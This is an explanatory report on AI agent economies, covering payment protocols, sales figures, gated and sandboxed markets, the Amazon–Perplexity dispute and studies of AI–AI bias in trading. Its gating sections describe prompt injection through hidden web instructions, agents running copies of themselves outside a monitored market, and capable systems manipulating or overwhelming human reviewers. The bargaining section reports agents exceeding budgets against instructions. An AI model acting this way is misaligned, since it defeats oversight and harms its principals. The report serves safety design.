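# Designing AI agent economies that stay open to human participation

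## What an agent economy is and how people take part in it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching, negotiating or paying, towards a goal with limited supervision. For example, Muse, the personal agent that Meta introduced in September 2026, can find a pair of boots, fill in the delivery address and pay. A chatbot that only recommends the boots is not an agent. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent economy is a set of linked markets in which agents transact with each other. In such an economy, a shop's stock-ordering agent might pay another program for a credit check before it commits to buying from a wholesaler's sales agent.

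Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, a talk written for Nordic merchants, notes that an agent has no money, rights or liabilities, so each one acts for a real legal entity, which pays from its own account. That entity can be a company, and Birch expects a growing share of agent activity to take place between businesses, with procurement agents reordering stock and finance agents paying invoices. An agent economy could therefore involve very few people, even with a legal entity responsible for every transaction.

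Human access is the extent to which people can enter an agent economy, understand it, trade or work in it, and change its course. It differs from permeability, which is the extent to which events in the agent economy affect the human economy and vice versa. For example, a crash among trading agents could drain pension funds whose members had no way to join the trading or follow it.

### One purchase, from instruction to delivery

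Suppose Ruth's washing machine breaks, and she tells her agent to find a replacement for under $600, delivered and installed by Friday.

The agent first looks for sellers. Some retailers let agents query their stock through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. If a retailer doesn't offer this connection, the agent reads its website as a shopper would. Before choosing, the agent also buys reliability records for two of the machines, at two cents each, from a data service that charges by the request.

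That purchase runs on x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) describes the sequence. The agent asks a server for the data. The server replies with "402 Payment Required", a web status code from 1997 that went unused for decades, along with a price, an address for the money and the tokens it accepts. The agent's wallet signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. The payment settles on a blockchain and the server releases the data. The agent doesn't need to open an account, and no person approves the purchase. Cards suit such purchases badly because, as Visa explains, a fixed card fee would be far larger than the payment. TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, lists MPP, a newer protocol for the same kind of trade, from the payment processor Stripe and the blockchain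 company Tempo.

The next step is negotiation. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google started, carries messages between agents from different makers, so one agent can learn what another offers, send it a request and track the request's progress. Ruth's agent asks a retailer's sales agent for a lower price in return for flexibility on the delivery time, and they settle on $540, including removal of the old machine.

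Most real purchases skip this stage. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, tracks the orders that agents place with its merchants. Its report *Agentic BFCM* (2026) found that 80% of these orders in the week of Black Friday went through the stores' own web pages. There the agent browses, fills the cart and pays the listed price like any other customer. The other 20% went through commerce protocols, chiefly OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, which give an agent direct access to a store's checkout.

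At the checkout, the retailer needs to know which agent is buying, whom it acts for, and whether that person told it to make the purchase. Birch thinks a merchant who cannot establish all three cannot manage fraud or disputes. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides evidence of the third with a mandate, a signed statement of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or do. The retailer charges Ruth's card. Its scheduling agent then offers the job of installing the machine to Tom, a self-employed plumber, who accepts it on his phone and does the work on Thursday.

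### Five roles for people

People can take part in such a market in at least five ways, and Ruth's purchase has room for all of them.

- A principal sets an agent's goal and limits, and lives with the result. Ruth did this with one sentence.
- A direct buyer or seller deals in the market personally. Ruth would have been one had she compared the machines and clicked "buy" herself. So is the owner of a repair shop who sells reconditioned machines over the counter.
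- A hired worker does a job that an agent, or an agent's principal, pays for. Tom is one, even though no person at the retailer chose him.
- An overseer watches what agents do and can stop them. Ruth would fill this role if her agent had to show her the order before paying, and so would an analyst at the retailer who reviews suspicious orders.
- A maker of the rules decides how the market works. Legislators do this, and so do card networks and the engineers who write the protocols.

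A person can easily have one of these roles without another. Ruth gave up buying directly for an afternoon, but she could go back to it because the retailer still has a website. If the retailer closed the site and sold only through a protocol, she could still instruct an agent but could no longer shop without one. Ruth was also the principal in the payment for the two-cent reliability records, but she couldn't act as overseer because the basic x402 exchange has no step for consulting her.

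Sellers face a similar split. Forter advises stores that agents choose from sellers whose product data is structured, whose prices and stock levels they can parse, and whose checkout they can complete. Birch predicts that agents will be much less likely than people to overlook a missing tax number, and quicker to go elsewhere. Customers' agents may therefore skip the repair shop even while it is open for business, leaving its owner able to buy through an agent but unable to sell to one.

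Being able to work in a market and being able to understand it are separate parts of human access. Tom still has a livelihood, at least this week, but may have no explanation if next month's jobs pay less or stop coming. Two programs may have made that decision in an exchange that nobody at the retailer has looked at.

Rule-making is the role that the fewest people hold, and one company's product decision can quickly change a market. In the week of 7 September 2026, 15% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through stores' own pages. By late November the share was 80%. Muse, an agent that buys through store pages, arrived in between and accounted for 53% of agent orders in the last week of November. This change probably helped direct buyers, since it gives shops a reason to maintain pages that people can also use. But shoppers had no formal say in it, and another popular agent with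 a different design could lower the share again.

### How much agents buy and sell in late 2026

Headline figures about AI and shopping mix up three things that Forter separates: AI-referred traffic (people who click through to a store from an AI assistant), AI-influenced sales (purchases in which AI played any part) and orders placed by an agent. The person hands over the buying only in the third case. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites rose 91% in a year, but that figure measures visits, not how much of the $15.6 billion agents spent.

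Agents bought very little by the narrow measure. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Stripe, whose digital wallet connects AI assistants to bank accounts, recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in all payments over the same days of 2025, so agents' share was about one dollar in 2,000, or somewhat less if the total grew. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) counts orders instead of dollars and puts agents' share at about one in 6,150. The two figures are closer than they look because agents place larger orders, averaging $218 on Forter's network against $98 for direct purchases.

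Agent purchases have grown steeply from almost nothing. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports Stripe's announcement that agent purchases had reached 115 times their level of 1 September, an annual rate above $1 billion. That implies a rate of around $9 million a year at the start of September, which is tiny for a company of Stripe's size. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. Travel made up more than 40% of agent spending on Stripe in early and mid-November, and retail made up 63% on Black Friday. According to Birch, Meta told investors that shopping was the most common use of Muse so far.

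Most shoppers still make their purchases themselves, even when they take advice from AI. In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and that 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. It is hard to say how long this will last, because the technology is so new. Stripe's head of economic research told the New York Times that buying through agents was "a three-month-old technology", and 41% of the people who did so on Stripe that weekend were doing it for the first time.

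Trade between pieces of software, by contrast, involves an enormous number of payments but not much money. TRM Labs identified about 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025, worth roughly $52.7 million in total. Consumers' agents spent more than a third of that sum through Stripe in four days, in perhaps 90,000 orders if Forter's average order size holds there too. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics firm, counted more than 138 million agent payments on one blockchain, Base. According to FintecDaily's account of the same data, 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less, and the largest category of purchase was the use of AI models, at a few cents for an answer or a piece of code. TRM's totals average 26 cents a payment, so a small minority of larger payments must account for most of the money. Visa says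 the average is a fraction of a cent, which is closer to the typical payment than to the mean.

Even these modest totals may overstate the trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies all x402 payments and concludes that the number of settlements is no guide to adoption, because interested parties can manufacture it. Someone who controls two wallets, for example, can make payments between them. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, a March 2026 post by the investor a16z crypto, compares two estimates for the same 30 days, $24 million from x402's own website and about $3 million from blockchain records. The lower estimate is easier to believe, since $24 million would be nearly half the total TRM found over the protocol's life.

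It is also unclear what counts as an agent economy. The post's examples of sellers are companies such as Firecrawl, which charges one cent per query for collecting data from web pages. The buyer may be an agent or an ordinary script on a timer, the seller is a fixed-price service, and neither side bargains. None of these counts isolates trade in which AI systems make choices on both sides, so the amount of such trade is unknown and probably small.

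Companies are building for a much larger market. *AI agents are learning to spend money. Who will handle the payments?* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that when Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026, it described a future in which agents continuously buy services from each other. Adebayo also cites a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that agents could mediate $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer commerce worldwide by 2030, where "mediate" covers much more than placing orders. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a nearer-term estimate from Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of the marketing group Accenture Song, that agents made under 1% of American purchases over the Black Friday weekend and could make 10% next year. Both forecasts come from firms that advise businesses on adopting AI, and a few months of growth from near zero are little help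 in judging either.

For now, people remain in these markets mainly because agents do so little of the buying. If the forecasts are even partly right, people's access will come to depend on how the markets work. Designers therefore need to know which designs keep which of the five roles open, and what drawbacks each design has. Ruth's purchase already shows some of these drawbacks. A retailer that serves both people and agents has to maintain two ways of selling. Asking Ruth to approve a $540 order takes a minute of her time, which she may well think worth it, but asking her about every two-cent lookup would take more of her attention than the data is worth.

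## Sandboxed, gated and open boundaries between agent and human markets

Ruth's agent bought her washing machine in the ordinary economy, from a shop that also serves people, paying in the same dollars they use. Agents could instead trade in a separate market. A sandbox is an agent economy whose designers restrict its exchanges with the outside. A gate is a controlled point where money, data or actions cross between the two. Such boundaries can protect people from agents' mistakes, but they can also shut people out, depending on who may cross and on what terms.

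### Origin and permeability

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, classifies agent economies by their origin and by how permeable their boundary with human markets is. An economy is intentional if somebody designed it for a purpose, and emergent if it grew up as people and firms adopted agents for their own reasons. The paper calls every combination a "sandbox economy", even one with no restrictions, in order to compare the default course with the alternatives.

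- Emergent and permeable: Shoppers, stores and payment companies took up agents one by one, and the agents' purchases move real goods and money. Ruth's purchase belongs here. In practice, such an economy amounts to agents taking part in the human one.
- Intentional and impermeable: A bank could build a closed test market in which lending agents bargain over invented loans before any of them deals with a customer. Tomašev and colleagues think high-risk sectors may need tests of this kind.
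- Intentional and permeable: Two travellers' agents want the same hotel room on the same night. In a market designed for such conflicts, one agent gives way and the other compensates it in a currency made for agents, which it can spend on a later request that matters more to its principal. The result is a real booking.
- Emergent and impermeable: Coding agents might start paying each other in credits for small favours, such as checking a few lines of code. If nobody else had a use for the credits, this trade would stay largely separate without anyone having planned it.

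These are the extremes of a range. A completely sealed economy would produce nothing outsiders could use, so every useful one has some contact with the outside.

Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property because it results from people's choices but no single actor controls it. In a market where agents trade credits that nobody can exchange for dollars, a hundred firms might keep to that rule until one broker starts buying credits for cash. Traders can then lose real money, and banks can accept credits as security for loans. A crash in the market could reach all hundred firms through their banks and customers, although none of them broke the rule. To seal the market again, the firms would have to stop this broker and any others who tried the same thing. The broker earns a fee on every exchange but bears only a small part of the damage from a crash. Economists call this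 a collective action problem, and it is why the researchers expect a permeable, unplanned agent economy to be the default.

Permeability also depends on how much of the economy runs through agents. Agents still buy so little that a complete failure of agent shopping would do little harm. If agents handled half of all trade, even a strict gate would have to let a lot through.

### Why an open market can still exclude people

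Permeability describes how far events spread, and human access describes what people can do about them. Speed alone can give a market high permeability but little human access. Tomašev and colleagues foresee "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If agents set freight prices through thousands of offers a second, every shop would pay those prices. No rule would stop a person from bidding, but a person's bid would always arrive too late.

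A gated market can still be easy for people to join. Its gates may limit how much money agents can take out while leaving people free to trade, work or inspect the records.

| | People shut out | People able to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Permeable | Agents set freight prices faster than anyone can bid, and every shop pays the result. | A store sells to people and agents from the same pages at the same prices. |
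| Gated | Only member firms' agents may trade, and the firms exchange their credits for dollars once a day. | Agents can move only limited sums out, but anyone may buy, take paid work, read the records and object to the rules. |

A policy may change one of these properties without changing the other. Gating the freight market could protect shops if the market suddenly collapsed, but people still couldn't bid in it.

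Access also differs by role. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, describes a group of agents that hires people for narrow expert tasks or physical jobs but sets all the objectives itself. Employment figures would make this market look more open than it is.

### Four kinds of gate

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes separating the agents' market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. The market's designers would list and monitor every channel to the outside and put a gate on each one.

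Some gates control data. Agents would get outside information through approved interfaces instead of browsing the web. On the web, an attacker can hide instructions in a page, and an agent that trusts them may leak its principal's data or authorise a fraudulent payment. An interface that returns only a product's name, price and stock level leaves little room for hidden instructions. But the agent then sees only the sellers the interface lists, so a repair shop missing from the list would get no orders from agents, even if it had the best offer.

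Transaction caps limit how much an agent can move across the boundary per payment or per day. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a related idea, in which a firm converts ordinary money into agent currency to give its agent a fixed "real-world action budget". A $500 budget limits the loss from one agent's mistakes to $500. Caps on individual agents give less protection against a firm that runs a thousand agents, each just under its limit, so owners need caps too.

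A separate currency partly shields everyone else's money from the agents' rapid trading. If the price of credits collapses, firms directly lose no more than they exchanged for them. This works only while someone controls the exchange. If anyone can swap credits for dollars at any time, people will save in credits and lend against them, and a collapse will hurt them as it would with any other asset. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want rules for the exchange, possibly with human oversight.

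A person would verify code, payments and messages leaving the market before they affected anything outside it. This works only if there are few enough for people to examine properly.

Gates can also divide a market internally. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, an agent that runs code and an agent with access to data can't contact each other directly. Requests between them have to pass through a slower, monitored gateway, which makes it harder for a fault in one part of the market to spread to the rest.

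### A payment through the gate

The two papers describe parts of a payment gate but don't combine them. The following example does, using invented figures. Suppose the retailer that sold Ruth her washing machine restocks through a gated market.

1. The retailer deposits $20,000 with the market's exchange and receives 20,000 credits. This is its agent's whole budget.
2. The agent requests wholesalers' prices through an approved interface. It can't open their websites.
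3. It buys a sales forecast from another agent for 30 credits. The payment settles at once and nobody reviews it, because no money leaves the market.
4. It agrees to buy 30 machines from a wholesaler's agent for 12,000 credits. The wholesaler wants dollars, so the exchange sets the credits aside and the order goes to the gate.
5. Software at the gate checks that both agents have registered owners, that the bank account belongs to the wholesaler and that the sum is below the retailer's daily cap of $15,000. If a check fails, the agent gets its credits back.
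6. An employee of the retailer sees the item, quantity, price and delivery date, and approves the order.
7. The exchange cancels the 12,000 credits and sends the wholesaler $12,000 from the retailer's deposit. The agent has 7,970 credits left.

If a hidden instruction tricked an agent into ordering 300 washing machines, this gate would stop the order because the price would far exceed the cap. It probably wouldn't catch an agent that paid 5% too much, because the employee sees one plausible order without the offers that led up to it, and the software doesn't check the price against what a washing machine should cost.

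### The leakage problem

Tomašev and colleagues describe a difficulty with every such gate, which they call the leakage problem. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but any channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. The channel used to pay the wholesaler could also be used to pay a fraudster, and a channel for sending out results could carry an agent's code to a computer that nobody monitors. Designers can remove the risk by closing the channel, but they also lose its benefits.

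Rules help least when a harmful transaction looks the same as a useful one. Suppose an agent asks to rent $200 of computing time from an approved supplier. It could use the time to run a sales forecast or to run a copy of itself outside the market. The amount and the supplier are the same in both cases, so a spending cap or a list of approved suppliers would either allow both or block both. To block only the harmful use, someone would have to check what the computer was running.

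Besides fraud, the researchers are worried about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might emerge. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and argue that it might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to each other. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report while others search for company filings, extract the figures and analyse the trends, and none of them could write the report alone. A patchwork AGI might have no launch date and no single developer to test it, so the researchers want controls on the market as well as on each agent.

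They concede that human checks may not be enough, because a highly capable system could manipulate the reviewers or send them more cases than they can handle. They propose combining gates with safety standards for individual agents, continuous monitoring and regulation. These layers give strong protection if they tend to fail for different reasons. That may be hard to arrange when several rely on similar AI models, since a message that deceives the filter at the gate may also deceive the monitor behind it.

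Both papers are conceptual, so neither measures how much a gated market would leak. The researchers recommend building prototypes for narrow, well-defined uses first, which seems the right way to find out.

### How tight the boundary should be

One argument for strict insulation is that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so without limits already in place, a crisis could spread beyond their market before anyone understood it. The 2010 flash crash in American shares is the usual cautionary example. Another argument is that permeability is a collective property, so closing an open market means persuading everybody who has come to depend on it. That is much harder than opening a closed market, so starting with a tight boundary keeps both options available.

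Strict insulation has drawbacks besides the lost trade. A sealed market is a poor test of how agents will behave with real money and real fraudsters. Insulation also gives power to whoever runs the gates. The operator decides which sellers appear in the approved data and what it costs to join, and might favour its own agents. A large retailer can afford to get its agents certified, but the owner of a repair shop may not bother. Tomašev and colleagues include this danger, the capture of market infrastructure, among the problems for regulators.

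The balance depends on what the agents do. Agents that deal in securities or control power supplies could do large damage that is hard to reverse, which justifies sealed testing followed by narrow gates. In ordinary shopping, a bad purchase usually costs one household a modest sum, and the buyer can often return the goods or dispute the charge. A compulsory gatekeeper for all agent shopping would probably do people more harm than the mistakes it prevented. This could change if millions of shoppers came to rely on a few similar agents that might all fail at once. Tomašev and colleagues also expect decisions about permeability to differ by sector.

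### Shops that keep agents out

Some barriers instead keep outside agents away from markets built for people. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) describes the steps Amazon has taken against crawlers, or programs that collect web pages, from Meta, Google, Perplexity and others. In November 2025, Amazon extended its rules to the program that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information.

Its longest dispute is with Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an optional shopping agent called the Assistant. The appeals court's opinion, published on FindLaw as *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, explains how the Assistant works. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact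 Amazon's directly.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's agents could not use the store. The dispute then centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website, which Perplexity chose not to use to announce the agent. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon blocked Comet on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string to get around the block. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store.

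Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick", while Perplexity called Amazon's demands a threat to user choice. In the first ruling, on 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the data they had obtained, according to the law firm commentary *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (Jones Day, 2026). She relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against a company that kept sending messages through its users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended her order while it considered the appeal.

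On 4 August it threw out the order. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the Assistant is a tool and that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, so Perplexity had probably not broken this law. They added that Amazon's reading could expose shoppers to criminal charges for using an agent. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation, and two civil liberties groups had warned that Amazon's reading would deter journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites.

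Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling was deliberately narrow. The opinion (FindLaw) leaves open what would happen on different facts, and a footnote preserves Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service.

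Amazon took up that invitation within days, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). It also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. As of late September, no injunction kept Comet out of the store, and the case was continuing on new grounds.

Amazon has started to block Meta's agent, Muse. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider struggle over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the details go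 into secure storage, where Muse can use them without reading them.

The August ruling may protect Muse less than it protects Comet. The appeals court gave weight to the fact that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Meta could hardly make that claim about Muse, which runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, likewise reads the decision as covering agents that run on a shopper's own machine.

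Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying that such services should respect a business's decision about whether to take part. The comparison is partly fair, because a store has good reasons to know when software is buying, such as dealing with fraud. But once an agent identifies itself, Amazon can block it, so a company that wants its agent to work there has a reason to hide it. Amazon could reduce that incentive by promising to admit agents that identify themselves and meet published security standards, though it would then give up its power to refuse them.

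Amazon also has a commercial reason to refuse. TechSpot puts Amazon's advertising revenue last year at $68 billion, around 10% of its total revenue, and sponsored listings have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the best offer. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. The advertising income gives it a strong incentive to keep a store that people can use, so Ruth's role as a direct buyer is fairly safe there. Her role as a principal is weaker, because if the blocks hold, she can use an agent that Amazon provides but not one she has chosen.

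## Why people trading directly with agents lose out, and what could help them

A market can admit people and still leave them worse off than the agents they trade with. Suppose Leila, who owns the repair shop, wants to sell reconditioned washing machines to shoppers' agents, and she writes the listings and answers messages herself. A shopper's agent may pick a rival's machine because software wrote its description. It may also accept another offer before she has seen its question. Some sales will be worth less than the time she needs to answer questions about them. She could get an agent, but a cheap one may bargain badly against a wholesaler's expensive one.

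The evidence for these four disadvantages is uneven. Most of it comes from experiments on models released between 2023 and 2025, and few of those experiments included human traders.

### A taste for machine-written offers

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether a model's choice between two items depends on who described them. They collected 109 product listings from an online store, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people. Five models (GPT-3.5, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and three open models from 2024) then wrote their own versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each listing to its facts, so the models worked from the same information without seeing the human prose. Each model then had to recommend one of two items, one described by a person and the other by a model, and saw every pair in both orders. Nobody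 told the models who had written each description.

A model might choose machine-written text because it is clearer. To check this, the researchers had 13 research assistants make the same kind of choice without knowing who wrote each text. Six people judged each type of text. The table shows how often models and people chose the item with the machine-written text.

| Type of text | Machine writer | Models' choice | People's choice |
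|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The gap for products is so wide that the models can't have been responding only to qualities these readers also valued. But 13 assistants with no money at stake are a poor stand-in for shoppers, and the models' choices may reflect real merits that the assistants missed. The comparison also can't show what the models were reacting to, which could be machine style itself or signs of class or nationality in the human writing. The film results are the weakest evidence, because the models wrote those summaries from only a title and a year, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style.

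*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answers a published letter about the study. It notes that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, so the human texts were not amateur work. It agrees that the study needs more judges. It also suggests that the models may show a "halo effect", in which a familiar style improves their assessment of whatever the text describes, though Leila loses the sale whether or not this is the cause.

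She may not need to match her prose to each shopper's model. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed Laurito and colleagues' data to test whether models favour their own writing in particular. Across 21,828 choices, a model's extra preference for its own text was about two percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the question is relevant to the business, but the data are public.

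A decent writing assistant would therefore probably help Leila sell to agents. It might hurt her sales to people, who chose GPT-4's product descriptions only 36% of the time, so she may need a separate listing for each audience. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of AI writing help a "gate tax" on human sellers. The tax is low for someone who already uses a chatbot, but a seller who doesn't know why orders have stopped won't know to pay it.

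The same preference appears in hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools were common. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then chose which summary was stronger, their own or the applicant's. After statistical controls for features such as length, vocabulary and tone, the larger models, mostly from 2024, showed a bias of 67% to 82%. The bias is the gap between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the applicant's. GPT-4o, with a bias of 82%, chose its own about 91% of the time and the applicant's 9%.

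Eighteen human annotators also compared samples of the summaries. The researchers checked three models against the annotators' choices, and these models tended to choose their own version even where the annotators preferred the applicant's. The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool listed five candidates twice, once with their own summary and once with the screening model's, and the model picked four of the ten entries for interview. Entries with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be picked, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. The effect on real hiring may well be smaller, because the models in the paired test saw only the summaries, while an employer's system would normally read the whole résumé.

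"Self-preference" is a slightly misleading name for this, because GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and the bias between models was much weaker than the bias against people. Both findings fit Żatuchin's account, in which models share similar preferences.

It is less clear whether the agents now shopping for people have this preference. Żatuchin's reanalysis covers the same old models, and nobody seems to have rerun the product experiment on models from 2026. One recent result is consistent with the preference persisting. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges rated human and machine stories about equally on most of eleven measures, while an AI judge gave every machine-written story full marks on several of them, including originality. Neither kind of judge knew who had written each story. Results for stories may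 not apply to sales listings, but the product experiment would be cheap to repeat.

### Late answers and tiny trades

Even a well-written offer has to arrive in time. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, question the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay for one. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

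The proposal that arrived first won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, while the third almost never won. The researchers reported a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first. The advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 chose contractors: it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5.

Every trader in this market was an agent and all the businesses were invented, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens to a person. Leila would probably still do badly if she reads her messages every twenty minutes and other sellers reply in seconds. It is harder to judge how much customers lose. If the competing proposals were as alike as the businesses in the researchers' companion test of search order, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. A test in which the late offer is clearly better would give a better measure of that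 loss.

Agents didn't shop better when they had more sellers to choose from. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned, so an agent may never write to Leila even if she is listed. When the list of sellers in the restaurant market grew from three to a hundred, customers using Claude Sonnet 4 got 65% less value from their purchases, while customers using GPT-4o got 4% less.

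Many trades, like those for Ruth's two-cent reliability records, are also too small to be worth a person's time. Someone paid $20 an hour earns two cents in less than four seconds.

Workers can also lose out when an agent splits work into very small jobs. Suppose an agent wants 3,000 photographs checked for damage and offers two cents for each. A person who needs three seconds per photograph could finish in two and a half hours and earn $60, or $24 an hour. But if the agent posts every photograph as a separate job, finding and accepting each one takes longer than checking it, and the person gives up. Software can easily accept 3,000 jobs. Letting workers bid for the whole batch would keep this work open to people at almost no cost to the buyer.

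### When one agent bargains better than the other

With her own agent, Leila could answer quickly and deal with small sums, but her income would then depend on how good that agent is. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, in bargaining over real cars, electronic devices and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to stay within it and not reveal it unless necessary. The two could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds.

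Compared with a baseline in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers given one of three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers given a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. The average sale was worth about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect house sales and may differ for cheaper goods such as washing machines.

If the pattern carries over, Leila has more to lose as a seller than Ruth has as a buyer. Suppose Leila spends $250 to buy and repair a machine that she could sell for $300. If her agent gives away 10% of the price, she gets $270, and her profit falls from $50 to $20.

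Some agents also ignored their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over its budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%. Even o3, which bargained best overall, overspent in nearly 3%. Buyers' agents with generous budgets settled sooner, and some told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. If Ruth's agent had told the retailer's agent that she wanted a machine "under $600", the retailer's agent would have had little reason to accept $540.

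Nobody in this experiment bargained for themselves, so it doesn't show whether Leila would do better haggling herself than sending a weak agent. Larger models got better deals than smaller ones in the same family. If better agents cost more, people with more money may get lower prices as buyers and higher prices as sellers.

### Do agents cooperate more readily with agents?

Three different things might make agents appear to favour dealing with each other in these results. A model may favour text in a machine's style without knowing who wrote it. It may favour a partner because it knows the partner is an AI. Or the person may be reluctant, and deal less openly with an agent than with another human. A simple comparison of agent–agent pairs with agent–human pairs would not separate these explanations.

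Laurito and colleagues measured the preference for style and found it strong in older models. Fewer studies have tested preference for a known AI, and their results conflict. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, showed eight models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Each model then bet $100 on which would predict better next time. The expert and the algorithm were the stronger predictor equally often, so a model that chose by track record would have backed each about half the time. In two of the six tasks, the models backed the algorithm about 70% of the time.

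When the researchers asked the same models whom they trusted, the models rated human experts higher than algorithms. The researchers ran these tests in mid-2024 and repeated them in January 2026 on newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The new models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and the remaining bias in their bets was of borderline statistical significance. But when asked whom they trusted, they rated the algorithm above the human more often than the older models had. Since these biases can shrink or reverse within eighteen months, they are a poor basis for permanent rules.

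Experiments with author labels also give mixed results. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) examines how AI judges score identical text under different names. In an earlier experiment that the paper recounts, Claude scored one text 0.77 higher when the label credited it to a rival model, while Gemini marked another text down by 0.28. Depending on the judge, only 19% to 62% of the label bias persisted from one document to the next. These findings show that a label can change a judgement, but not that AI judges consistently favour other AIs.

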